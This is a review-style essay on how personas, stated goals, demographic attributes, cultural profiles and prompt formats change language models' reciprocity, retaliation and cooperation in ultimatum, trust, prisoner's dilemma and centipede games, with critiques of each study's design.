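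*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) varied the sex of both players in an ultimatum game by giving them surnames with "Mr" or "Ms". Men accepted an offer of $2 out of $10 from women 60 per cent of the time, while women accepted the same offer from men 20 per cent of the time. Pairs of two men and pairs of two women had similar acceptance rates. If the effects of the two players' sexes add up, the responder's sex and the proposer's sex each account for about half of the 40-point gap. The responder's half is an effect of the persona on retaliation, and the proposer's half is a difference in how responders treated men and women who made the same offer.

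The gap was much smaller in Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, and it ran in the opposite direction. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), the lowest offer that male responders would accept was only about 4 per cent higher than the lowest that female responders would accept, whereas the men in the 2022 experiment accepted more than the women did. Average offers stayed between 46 and 48 per cent for every pairing of men and women.

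### One attribute at a time

A long biography makes it hard to tell which detail had an effect. The personas in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, for example, combined age, gender and country with 21 behavioural measures. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) changed one attribute at a time, with prompts such as "I want you to act as a male decision maker". They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with 14 personas covering gender, age, education, ethnicity and occupation.

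Each model made five decisions, 100 times per persona. It divided money as a dictator, made an offer in the ultimatum game, stated the lowest offer it would accept, contributed to a group project and took a gamble. The researchers then compared each persona with the same model without one and calculated

sensitivity = significant differences / all comparisons

after correcting for the number of tests. Across all 280 comparisons, the score was 35.7 per cent.

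The responder's decision was the most sensitive to demographic personas, at 51.8 per cent (29 of 56 comparisons). Contributions to the group project were the least sensitive, at 12.5 per cent. The responder result is the best evidence that these personas can change negative reciprocity, because the lowest acceptable offer marks the point at which the model starts to punish.

The score counts how often a persona had a detectable effect but doesn't measure its size or direction. Without a persona, GPT-4o was willing to accept $1 out of $100 in every run. Because this baseline doesn't vary, even a small rise in the average can be statistically significant. The baseline is also so low that a persona couldn't make GPT-4o noticeably more forgiving.

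Occupations had a significant effect in 48.3 per cent of comparisons, and the other attributes in 26.3 per cent. Jobs may carry stronger associations than age or sex, but Wang and colleagues also gave the model a list of each job's tasks. Personas with a job therefore included much more text, some of which might have suggested how to behave. Switching from an open answer to a list of options produced a significant change in 55 per cent of comparisons, a higher share than for occupations or the other attributes.

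Comparing a persona with a baseline without one can also mislead. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that male and female identities may both shift a model's answers in the same direction. Each shift would then look like a gender effect, even if the model treated both identities the same. Comparing the male persona directly with the female one avoids this mistake.

### Profiles from a world survey

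*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* bases the personas in its simulator, Light Society, on real people's answers to the World Values Survey. It turns 96,125 survey records into short descriptions that begin "You are..." and cover country, age, gender, education, employment, income, religion, ethnicity and self-identified social class.

In the trust game, receivers simulated by Gemini 2.0 Flash returned more money when they received more, and the relationship was roughly linear. The share they returned fluctuated without a clear trend, so the rising amounts are weak evidence of reciprocity.

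The researchers found that returns varied with the receiver's education and place of residence even when they held the transfer constant. They suggest that socially advantaged personas reciprocate more. But these personas might also give more to someone who had never trusted them. In real profiles, education also tends to go with income and country, so isolating the effect of education would require rerunning the same profiles with only the education changed.

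Average transfers and returns differed between the two models tested, but in both, senders with more education or a higher social class sent more. The breakdown of returns by social background comes only from Gemini.

The gap between young and old senders became clearer as the researchers added players. In a one-shot game between strangers, extra players can't affect anyone else's choice, so they only make the estimate less noisy. A larger simulation therefore measures the model's association between age and trust more precisely, but it doesn't make that association any closer to how young and old people behave.

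*Light Society* also ran an ultimatum game, in which responders rejected low offers far more often than high ones. Over ten rounds, the average offer fell from 40 per cent of the money to 27 per cent. Rejections peaked at 19 per cent in the seventh round and dropped to about 2 per cent by the end. If the responders knew when the game would end, the drop suggests that many had been rejecting offers to get better ones later rather than to retaliate. The rates cover all the profiles together, so they don't show which backgrounds made a model more punitive.

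### Personas that make punishment vary

Without personas, many copies of a model behave alike. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), GPT-4o could pay $2 to take $6 from a player who had kept all of her $10 instead of sharing it. Without a persona, it did so every time, even at a temperature of 1. With personas, it punished her 64.8 per cent of the time when a later partner would learn of the decision and 48.9 per cent when the decision was private.

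This effect is large, but it is not clearly due to demographics. One persona is a 52-year-old corporate executive who is "calculating, manipulative, and focused solely on personal gain". Another is a 36-year-old charity director described as altruistic. The prompt also stated each persona's "cooperation tendency" and asked how the character weighed fairness against its own payoff. The personality descriptions, the stated tendencies or the fairness question could each have caused the variation, even if age, sex and job had no effect.

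The punishment rate also depends on which personas the researchers included. More ruthless executives would presumably have lowered it, so 64.8 per cent is not an estimate of how often people in general punish. Because the observed player always kept everything, the experiment can't show whether the personas would have spared someone who shared.

In a second stage, the observer became the receiver in a trust game. Cross and colleagues compared the results with those of the human experiment they were replicating. The table gives the average share of the money returned, with standard deviations in brackets.

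| | Had punished | Had not punished |
|---|---|---|
| People | 45% (22) | 37% (26) |
| GPT-4o with personas | 55% (9) | 45% (11) |

The personas reproduced the difference between the two groups, but they returned 8 to 10 percentage points more than people did and varied less than half as much. Cross and colleagues treated a set of prompts as validated if it produced a significant effect in the same direction as the human one, so a set can pass even when its average return and variation differ from those of people.

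The personas also did not make senders respond to a partner's record. Senders with personas gave partners 48 per cent of their money whether or not the partners had punished. They favoured the punishers only after another prompt to think about what kind of person their partner was.

### Countries, cultures and prompt languages

*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) tested much richer cultural personas. The study gave GPT-3.5 profiles of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the Aché of Paraguay, and asked it to accept or reject ultimatum offers from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Rejection patterns differed significantly between the societies. But for the societies with human data, the model consistently rejected more offers than the real people had.

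González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that the profiles may reflect societies that have become more integrated into markets since the fieldwork. Only new fieldwork could confirm this, and until then the mismatch counts against the simulation. The fieldwork on most of these groups dates from 2001 or earlier, so GPT-3.5 may also have encountered the published results in training. The Yanomami persona avoids this problem because nobody had run these games with the Yanomami, but that also means its results can't be checked against human data. This persona was one of the least generous in the dictator role, but it often rejected low offers.

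The cultural profiles covered core values and economic customs as well as location, so they could describe sharing norms directly. Giving only a nationality would be a stricter test. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), telling models they were from China or asking the questions in Chinese made their survey answers less like those of Americans. Survey answers reflect stated values, which can differ considerably from what a model does in a game.

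Prompt language does change play in games. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) had models contribute to a group project for ten rounds. Contributions often fell faster in Vietnamese than in English and ended lower. Group averages can't show whether models prompted in Vietnamese were quicker to withdraw support from free riders or put more weight on their own payoff from the start. A small early difference could also have grown over the rounds if players copied one another.

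In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), five models cooperated at different rates in different languages, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts worded the player's objective differently from the others. The paper therefore attributes the differences to the whole prompt and not to language or culture.

### Simulation or stereotype?

The available numbers don't allow a clean comparison between demographic and selfish personas. The selfish persona cut ChatGPT-4's estimated return from about 69 per cent of the tripled money to about 14 per cent, but none of the demographic experiments compares one model's returns with and without a persona. For rejections, the 40-point gap between men and women in the 2022 experiment is larger than the 23-point rise in acceptance between Ferraz and colleagues' mildest and middle dark personas. Gemma's gap is tiny, which suggests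 that the 40-point gap reflects one early model more than sex as a persona trait.

Even a large demographic effect could reflect a stereotype. People seldom state their age, sex or ethnicity when they write, so much of what a model learns about a group comes from other people's descriptions. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that a model with a demographic persona tends to resemble outsiders' descriptions of the group more than it resembles the group's members. This problem is especially clear for the small-scale societies, because their profiles drew on sources such as Wikipedia and *National Geographic*.

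Stereotypes can still get the direction of a real difference right. In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023), GPT-4 reproduced the differences between Americans and South Koreans on all five major personality traits. But its average ratings were too high, and its simulated people were too similar to one another, much like the receivers in Cross and colleagues' trust game.

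A better test would use a human pattern that few people would guess. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* cites an experiment on a representative German sample in which men's trust and reciprocity rose with age and later declined, while women's did not change with age. Researchers could give a model personas that differ only in age and sex, and ask each one how much it would return for every possible transfer. A model relying on the stereotype that older women are kinder would wrongly predict that women return more as they age.

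## What changes when the prompt states a goal or a preference instead of a character?

Phelps and Russell cast a model as "a ruthless equities trader", which leaves open how such a trader treats people who have wronged him. He might accept a low offer because some money is better than none, or refuse it to protect his reputation for toughness. The goal "You only care about your own payoff" is much less ambiguous. Combined with known payoffs, it usually implies a particular action, so researchers can work out that action in advance and check whether the model takes it.

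Some prompts fall between describing a character and stating a goal. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model to divide $100 under two system prompts that differ by a single word, "generous" or "selfish". This makes the comparison very clean, but "selfish" still names a trait rather than a quantity to maximise.

### What each goal implies

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave models one of three goals: to care only about their own payoff, the total payoff of both players, or fairness between players. If fairness means equal payoffs, the goals imply the following play in one-shot games.

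| Goal | Return in the trust game | Response to an unequal ultimatum offer | Paying to punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Nothing | Accept anything above zero | Never |
| Total payoff | Any amount, since the total stays the same | Accept | Never |
| Equal payoffs | Enough to make the players equal | Reject, since both then get nothing | When it narrows the gap |

None of the three goals involves reciprocity, although the equality goal produces rejections that look like retaliation. A responder with this goal would also reject an unequal split chosen by a random device, because the goal does not depend on the proposer's conduct.

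An own-payoff goal can still produce conditional cooperation when the game continues. Suppose that each round of a prisoner's dilemma has a probability δ of being followed by another, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection and always defects after that. With the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, constant cooperation earns 3/(1 − δ) on average, and constant defection earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well if

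3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.5

A model with this goal should therefore defect when the chance of another round is 40 per cent and cooperate when it is 60 per cent. If it cooperates equally often in both cases, it isn't following the goal. A ruthless trader persona sets no such threshold, so it would be hard to tell from the same result whether the model was following the persona.

### Early goal prompts

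Horton and colleagues first ran their experiments on GPT-3. A 2026 revision uses GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek, which played six dictator games 100 times with each goal. All four models followed the goal they were given almost perfectly. Without a goal, Llama tended to choose selfishly, while the others tended to maximise the total payoff.

The exceptions included a game in which the fairest option was spiteful. DeepSeek and Llama did not choose it, even when told to care only about fairness, and neither did any of the people in the original experiment. A fairness goal might therefore produce fewer rejections in the ultimatum game than it logically implies, because rejecting an offer also makes both players equal by destroying money.

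Dictator games can't show reciprocity, but Horton and colleagues also used two-stage games in which the first player could let the second decide. They mixed agents with the three goals in the proportions that best matched people's choices in the dictator games. For GPT-4o, 53 per cent of the agents were self-interested, 37 per cent maximised the total and 10 per cent cared about fairness. Across the four models, these mixtures predicted people's choices in the two-stage games with roughly half the squared error of the same models without goals (0.094 compared with 0.182). Much of this improvement therefore required no reciprocity, though reciprocity could account for some of the remaining error.

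*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* prompted a model playing the proposer in the ultimatum game to care about either fairness or itself. The fair proposer offered about 40 out of 100 and the selfish one about 30. Both offers are well above the near-zero offer that standard theory predicts when both players are known to be selfish. An offer of 30 could still be a selfish player's best guess at what the responder would accept, because people often reject low offers and the proposer faced the same responder for five rounds.

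### When every persona also has a goal

Many persona experiments also give the model a goal, which the researchers don't treat as part of the persona. Phelps and Russell, Sakai and colleagues, and Jackson and colleagues all told every player, whatever its character, that the aim was to earn money or points.

Comparisons between personas remain fair because all of them receive the same selfish goal, but they measure what a character adds to that goal. An altruistic persona contradicts the goal, so the model has to prioritize one instruction over the other. A selfish persona mostly repeats the goal, so if it changes little, the goal may already have made the baseline selfish.

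Some evidence suggests that stating a goal in the prompt affects the results. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* cites an earlier simulation of the ultimatum game that came closer to human results when the researchers left out the instruction to maximise profit and stated what the players would be paid. Researchers could measure the goal's effect directly by running every persona with and without it.

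### Self-interest by prompt and by fine-tuning

A stated goal, unlike a character, requires the model to work out which action serves it. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested whether GPT-4o could do this in one-shot, two-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game, each with six sets of payoffs. In their prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, and the model stated what it would do after each possible first move.

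One system prompt told GPT-4o to be purely self-interested and earn as many points as possible. Another told it to consider its own points and also whether its action would lead to good outcomes if the other player did the same. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o, which means that they trained the model further on examples. Each copy received 400 worked solutions to the prisoner's dilemma. One set maximised the player's own payoff, and the other maximised

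0.5 × own payoff + 0.5 × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

The table shows how often each version made each choice. Returning money in this trust game is a yes-or-no decision.

| | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Returns money | Accepts an unequal offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-payoff prediction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| People | 31% | 6% | 33% | 91% |
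| GPT-4o, baseline | 98% | 2% | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-4o, self-interest prompt | 100% | 34% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, moral prompt | 99% | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, self-interest fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 55% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, moral fine-tuning | 89% | 6% | 88% | 49% |
| o3-mini, baseline | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The self-interest prompt almost completely failed to make GPT-4o act in its own interest. The model still rewarded cooperation every time, although defecting would have earned it more. It also cooperated with defectors far more often than at baseline. With one set of payoffs, cooperating with a defector earned it 10 points instead of 25 and gave the defector 90. This is the opposite of what the goal implies, so GPT-4o was probably misreading the game.

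Lu and colleagues limited each answer to 20 characters, so GPT-4o had little room to work out the payoffs. In the dictator games, where it followed the same kind of goal, it only had to compare two sums of money. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, matched the own-payoff prediction almost exactly without the special prompt.

However, the baseline prompt also set a goal by telling models to choose whatever they thought would maximise their points. The self-interest prompt therefore only strengthened a goal GPT-4o already had, and o3-mini may have been following the baseline instruction rather than showing a selfish default. The moral prompt dropped that instruction, so it differs from the baseline in two ways.

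The wording of the rules also mattered more than the stated goal. GPT-4o cooperated after defection 95 per cent of the time with the instructions originally written for people, compared with 2 per cent under the researchers' reworded baseline. The trust-game results need particular caution because the printed instructions are inconsistent. The opening description lets the second player move only after the first chooses "RIGHT", but the list of payoffs gives her a choice only after "LEFT".

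The moral prompt had a clearer effect on retaliation. The table below shows how often GPT-4o accepted each unequal split of 100 points. Rejecting an offer left each player with 10 points.

| Points offered | Baseline | Self-interest prompt | Moral prompt | Self-interest fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 35 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 96% |
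| 25 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 24% |
| 20 | 96% | 100% | 4% | 14% |
| 15 | 54% | 74% | 0% | 0% |

When GPT-4o rejected the lowest offer, it lost 5 points and the proposer lost 75. The self-interest prompt made it reject this offer less often, as the goal implies, while the moral prompt made it reject every time. Lu and colleagues point out that a player who follows their moral theory would accept any offer, so the prompt did not produce the intended preference. Like Ferraz and colleagues' fairness-minded persona, the morally prompted model punished unfairness more than a self-interested one did.

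As the second player in the prisoner's dilemma, the game used for training, the copy fine-tuned for self-interest always defected, as intended. It did so whatever its partner had done, so it neither rewarded nor retaliated. But in the ultimatum game it rejected most offers of 25 or less, giving up the amount offered. Lu and colleagues describe its overall acceptance rate of 56 per cent as high, yet the untrained model accepted 92 per cent and a self-interested player would accept every offer. The training evidently taught the model self-interested play in the prisoner's dilemma more successfully than it taught the general goal of self-interest.

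The researchers conclude that prompting changes surface behaviour and that fine-tuning can instil a preference. Their results support the claim about prompting for GPT-4o when it has to answer immediately. Spelling out the payoffs may help, since Ferraz and colleagues' models mostly followed personas that explained why €8 was better than nothing, but such a prompt also does the calculation for the model.

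### Giving a model someone's measured preferences

A prompt can also describe how much a person values someone else's payoff, using choices that the person has already made. Psychologists measure this weight as Social Value Orientation. A person makes six choices, each among nine ways to divide points with somebody else, and her score is an angle:

angle = arctan((other player's average − 50) / (own average − 50))

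A higher angle means a player gave more weight to the other player. Scores from about 22 to 57 degrees count as cooperative, and those from about −12 to 22 as individualistic. A player who always took the most points for herself, but broke ties in the other player's favour, would score about 8 degrees.

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the six choices real participants had made, and the resulting score and label. They told each model to act on these preferences, or to predict what a participant who held them would do. The models included GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5, all with reasoning switched off.

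The models then played the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking three-quarters of the pot. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. After six passes, the players split the 280 points equally in one version and get nothing in the other.

If both players are self-interested and expect the other to be, the game would end on the first move. In the equal-split version, the player with the last move would take 180 points rather than pass and get 140. The other player would expect this and take 150 one move earlier rather than be left with 60. The same reasoning applies to every earlier move, so the first player would take 30 at the start.

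Higher scores made the models pass more often at every decision except the last one in the version that ends with nothing, where passing hurts both players. Most of these passes are poor evidence of reciprocity, because the player may be passing in hope of a larger pot later. The game can't show retaliation, because taking ends the game before the other player can respond.

The last decision in the equal-split version is more informative. The player has seen her partner pass three times, and if she passes too, she gives up 40 points to raise the partner's payoff by 80. According to the curves Saponara and colleagues fitted to the pooled results, a model with a score of 8 would pass about 46 per cent of the time and a model with a score of 37 about 67 per cent.

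This increase may reflect reciprocity, unconditional generosity or both. The higher score also raised the rate of passing on the first move, before the partner had done anything, from about 74 to 88 per cent. A dictator game with the same two final payoffs would show how much of the increase depends on the partner's earlier passes.

A score of 8 is close to pure self-interest, yet the models with that score passed in almost half of these final decisions. This may be partly because the profile describes past choices and leaves the model to infer a goal, some prompts asked for predictions about people, and three of the models did badly on a test of their understanding of the game. But confusion probably explains only part of it, because the same models took the money about 90 per cent of the time when passing would have left both players with nothing.

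Adding the profiles brought the models' play closer to people's, cutting the average error by 25 per cent in the version that ends with nothing and by 36 per cent in the equal-split version. But in the version that ends with nothing, taking or passing at random would still have matched people better than six of the eight models did. The models also had no stable preference of their own to override. GPT-5.4, for example, went from self-interested to prosocial when the researchers asked it to predict a participant's choices instead of making its own.

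### Profiles that include reciprocity

Social Value Orientation measures how much someone values another person's payoff, regardless of what that person has done. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* used profiles that also cover reciprocity. The profiles came from 1,000 Americans whose economic behaviour researchers had measured in 21 ways. Two of these measured reciprocity, two measured willingness to punish, and others measured altruism or trust. A shorter version of the profile kept six measures, including one of reciprocity and one of antisocial punishment.

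GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro played the ultimatum game as each of the 1,000 people. Without a profile, the models accepted almost any offer above 20 coins out of 100. With a profile, they rejected more unfair offers, and their acceptance rate rose more gradually as offers improved, as it does in people. For GPT-4o, the full profile cut the distance between the model's responses and people's by about two-thirds. Gemini matched people better with the short profile.

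These results show that a set of measured preferences can make models more willing to punish, but they don't show which preference is responsible. The researchers never changed reciprocity while holding the other measures constant, and every profile also included demographic details and a reasoning test score. A model could be responding to altruism or attitudes to risk rather than reciprocity.

The profiles also don't specify how an entry such as "Reciprocity: High" followed by −0.125, where zero is the average person, should affect the response to an offer of 20 coins. Raising only the reciprocity score by one or two standard deviations, then doing the same for each punishment score separately, would show which entries affect the models' decisions.

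### System prompts without a stated goal

Deployers' system prompts often include neither a character for the game nor a goal about money, but they may still affect how a model treats other players. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight system prompts on eight models in the dictator game. One prompt was empty, three were short, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four were long prompts from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots. The researchers used ten wordings of the task, so that no single phrase would determine the result, and ran each up to ten times.

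Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28 per cent on average. The short prompts made little difference except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's and Grok's long prompts each made several models more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Claude's prompt had no significant effect. The evidence on Llama is unclear, because Einwiller and colleagues list it both among the models that became more generous and among those that hardly changed.

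Phelps and Russell's control group gave much less. The instruction to earn money could be part of the reason, but Phelps and Russell also used an older model and different wording.

These experiments measure giving, not reciprocity, so if a model returned more in a trust game under the same long prompts, it might just have become more generous to everyone.

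## Does the induced behaviour carry over to other games, wordings and model versions?

A developer who gives a model a selfish or agreeable persona will rarely use it with the same game, wording and model version that researchers tested, so their results may not carry over.

| Kind of stability | What it would look like in the data |
|---|---|
| Across games | The persona that repays least in the trust game also rewards cooperation least in the prisoner's dilemma |
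| Across wordings | Two descriptions of the same character produce similar reward and retaliation responses |
| Across rounds | The model answers a defection in round nine much as it did in round two |
| Across model versions | The persona moves an old and a new model in the same direction from their own baselines |
| Between words and actions | The model's prediction of what the character will do matches what it does in the role |

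Personas can keep the same rank order across games even when their levels of cooperation or giving shift. Phelps and Russell's five groups ranked identically in the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, although the control group was close to the altruists in the first and far below them in the second. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern between two models without personas. When its group game was reworded as a "community project initiative", a Llama model still contributed almost everything, while OpenAI's o1-mini contributed more than before but still much less than Llama. The new wording was run only once, so the size of o1-mini's increase is uncertain.

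Someone choosing the more generous of two prompts only needs the order of the prompts to stay the same across games, wordings and model versions. A claim that a persona makes a model more retaliatory also requires the model to keep retaliating more with the persona than at baseline.

### One persona in three formats

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same persona written as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. The persona describes a player who maximises its long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in its opponent's play and stays competitive. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the common payoffs 30 times per format. Each model also played four scripted partners: tit-for-tat, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector.

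The table shows changes in cooperation, in percentage points, relative to the paragraph. The figures for scripted partners are the average absolute change across the four.

| Model | Bullets, against a copy | Bullets, scripted partners | Table, against a copy | Table, scripted partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | 27.1 | −1.2 | 58.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | 31.5 | −14.3 | 42.9 |
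| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | 7.0 | −36.0 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | 10.1 | −7.7 | 5.5 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the bullets. This 75-point gap is more than twice the 33-point gap between Phelps and Russell's most and least cooperative personas.

The three texts differ slightly, though most researchers would probably have treated them as interchangeable. The paragraph opens with "You are a strategic participant", while the bullets make staying "strategic and competitive" a separate instruction. The program also recorded a defection when it couldn't parse an answer after one retry, which would lower cooperation in any format that produced more unreadable answers.

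These changes in cooperation don't necessarily mean that the format changed reciprocity. Suppose that a model cooperates after the first round until its partner defects, then always defects. If it always opens with cooperation, two copies will cooperate in every round. Now suppose that a new format makes it open with defection half the time but changes nothing else. Both copies open with cooperation in a quarter of games and cooperate throughout. In half the games only one does, and the pair then manages just two cooperative moves out of 20. In the remaining quarter they never cooperate. The average rate is

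0.25 × 100% + 0.5 × 10% + 0.25 × 0% = 30%

When the model plays against itself, cooperation falls by 70 points, although it responds to its partner exactly as before. Against a constant cooperator, the same change would lower cooperation by only 5 points. A small change in a model's opening move can therefore have a much larger effect on cooperation when the model plays against itself.

Self-play results can also hide a large change in behaviour. GPT-5.2 cooperated with a copy of itself almost equally often whether the prompt used a paragraph or a table, but its play against scripted partners changed by an average of 59 points. Copies that nearly always cooperate rarely face defection, so their games reveal little about how they would respond to it. Telling whether the format changed reciprocity would require separate figures for the change against the scripted partner that always cooperates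 and the one that always defects.

In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the persona's format affected cooperation more than the wording of the game or the presentation of its history. With the persona written as a paragraph, describing the game in standard, moral or risk-related terms changed GPT-5.2's cooperation with its copy by up to 19.3 points, and the other models' by 9 points or less. Showing the history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics, had a significant effect only on GPT-5.2, of up to 6.2 points.

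*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that rescaling a game's payoffs changed how often its five models cooperated and which sequences of moves they chose. The paper suggests that a persona's effect may also depend on this scale, so a persona tested with payoffs of 3 and 5 points might work differently with 300 and 500.

Researchers can easily test part of this sensitivity to wording by shuffling a persona's sentences, as *Interpolative Decoding* (2025) did for personality prompts in the dictator game. Shuffling keeps the content the same, so any difference in play must come from the sentence order or from chance.

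Some evidence on agreeableness depends less on the wording of a persona prompt. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, steering a model towards agreeableness lowered its median retaliation score in the prisoner's dilemma from 1 to 0.25 and raised its median forgiveness score from 0 to 0.75. This matches the greater leniency Sakai and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but not their GPT-5 result.

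### The same instructions in several games

Some of the prompts already described had similar effects in more than one game. Jackson and colleagues' altruism scores raised both gifts and trust-game returns, though perhaps only generosity, rather than reciprocity, carried over. Lu and colleagues' self-interest prompt made GPT-4o retaliate less in both the ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma, even though retaliating less served its own payoff only in the ultimatum game. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' demographic personas often affected ultimatum responses but seldom affected contributions to the group project, so testing only the group project could have missed most of their influence.

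*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of games, but without personas. The researchers repeated a human experiment with 121 one-shot games in which both players choose at the same time. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 points and mutual defection 5. The payoff *S* for cooperating with a defector ranged from 0 to 10, and the payoff *T* for defecting against a cooperator ranged from 5 to 15.

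Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation rates across these games correlated with people's at 0.89. Qwen 2.5 7B came closer to what standard game theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.93. Cera Palatsi and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need personas to reproduce aggregate human behaviour. Personas could still have an effect, and a model without one may not resemble any particular person. Its average can match people's even if no simulated player behaves consistently from game to game.

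The match also depended on how the researchers obtained the answers. When Llama had to choose immediately, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern became clear after the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning and used a second model to discard answers with logical errors. An experiment that asks for an immediate choice might therefore make a persona look unstable when the model has only misread some payoffs.

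The player types found in the human data would make a good test of personas across games. The original researchers sorted most players into types that each followed a simple rule. "Optimists" cooperated when *T* was below 10, "pessimists" when *S* was above 5, and "envious" players when *S* was at least as large as *T*. "Trustful" players always cooperated. A model with an envious persona should follow the envious rule in all 121 games, including those where an optimist would do the opposite. This would test whether the persona is stable but not whether the model reciprocates, because the players move simultaneously and only once. Adding a record of the partner's earlier conduct could test both.

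### Fifteen rounds with a talkative partner

Leon and colleagues wrote 20 Portuguese characters for a repeated game called Split or Steal, which has the same payoffs as the common prisoner's dilemma. The characters include a woman who forgives easily, a car salesman who thinks of his own profit, and Hugo, a 27-year-old who retaliates if betrayed. Before each choice, the character exchanged messages with a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini. The study ran 160 sessions of 15 rounds, which works out at one session for each combination of persona, model and temperature setting.

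Both players chose Split in about 74 per cent of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11 per cent. Leon and colleagues sorted the characters into five groups by personality traits, and all five groups cooperated more often than not. The two "Analytical" characters, a detached woman and a risk-taker, reached mutual cooperation least often and were among the most likely to exploit their partner. Because the group had only two characters, this result may reflect their biographies more than any shared trait.

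The partner had a fixed prompt but no fixed strategy, so it could react to each character's words and moves. Different characters therefore effectively faced different partners. One of the models, Ministral, often announced its decision in its message, which gave the partner a chance to respond before choosing. Leon and colleagues recommend scripted policies for future experiments.

The study measured stability across rounds with a switch rate, the share of rounds from the second onwards in which an agent changed its previous move. Two of the four models, Phi-4 and Ministral, chose Split in every round of most sessions, for a switch rate of zero. But a tit-for-tat player whose partner always cooperates would also have a switch rate of zero. Hugo's group mostly cooperated as well, and the partner seldom exploited anyone. Hugo therefore had few betrayals to avenge, so his cooperation doesn't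 show that his vengeful persona failed.

The same problem makes the study's strategy labels hard to interpret. At the lower temperature, Gemma 3 often matched grim trigger or a strategy that changes its move after the partner steals, while at the higher temperature it more often matched tit-for-tat. When the partner rarely steals, these strategies make nearly the same moves, so one or two choices can change the label. The scores for retaliation and forgiveness don't make the labels easier to interpret, because they are the shares of the partner's steals that the agent answered with Steal and with Split, and so always add up to 1.

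### How much of the past the prompt shows

A language model has access to earlier rounds only if the prompt includes them, so the amount of history is part of the prompt's design. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) varied this amount in a simulation of 100 agents run by Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents moved around a flat space and played the prisoner's dilemma with anyone nearby. Each agent had random Big Five personality scores, and its prompt included its last one, two or three interactions with each neighbour, or none. In a second condition, the agents had no personality scores.

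| Past interactions shown | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% | 6.3 |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% | 57.4 |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% | 61.1 |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% | 43.1 |

The personalities seem to have an enormous effect when the prompt includes one past interaction, but almost none when it includes no history. Qiu found nothing similar after removing the history from games between Llama agents. How much memory matters evidently depends on the model, the game or both.

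Hishiki and colleagues argue that agents with low agreeableness or high neuroticism spread distrust, which longer memories sustain. Their comparison doesn't isolate this mechanism. The random scores averaged 0.5, which the prompt described as typical of a human. If Gemini is more agreeable than that by default, the scores made the population less agreeable on average as well as more varied. Giving every agent a score of exactly 0.5 would separate the two effects.

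Low cooperation in this simulation is also different from retaliation, because many agents may have been avoiding partners they distrusted instead of punishing them. Agents could move away from one another, and they lost points for mutual defection but not for isolation. An isolated agent that chose "defect" harmed nobody. In the runs with personalities, the average number of neighbours fell from 17.6 without memory to 2.5 with memory of three past interactions.

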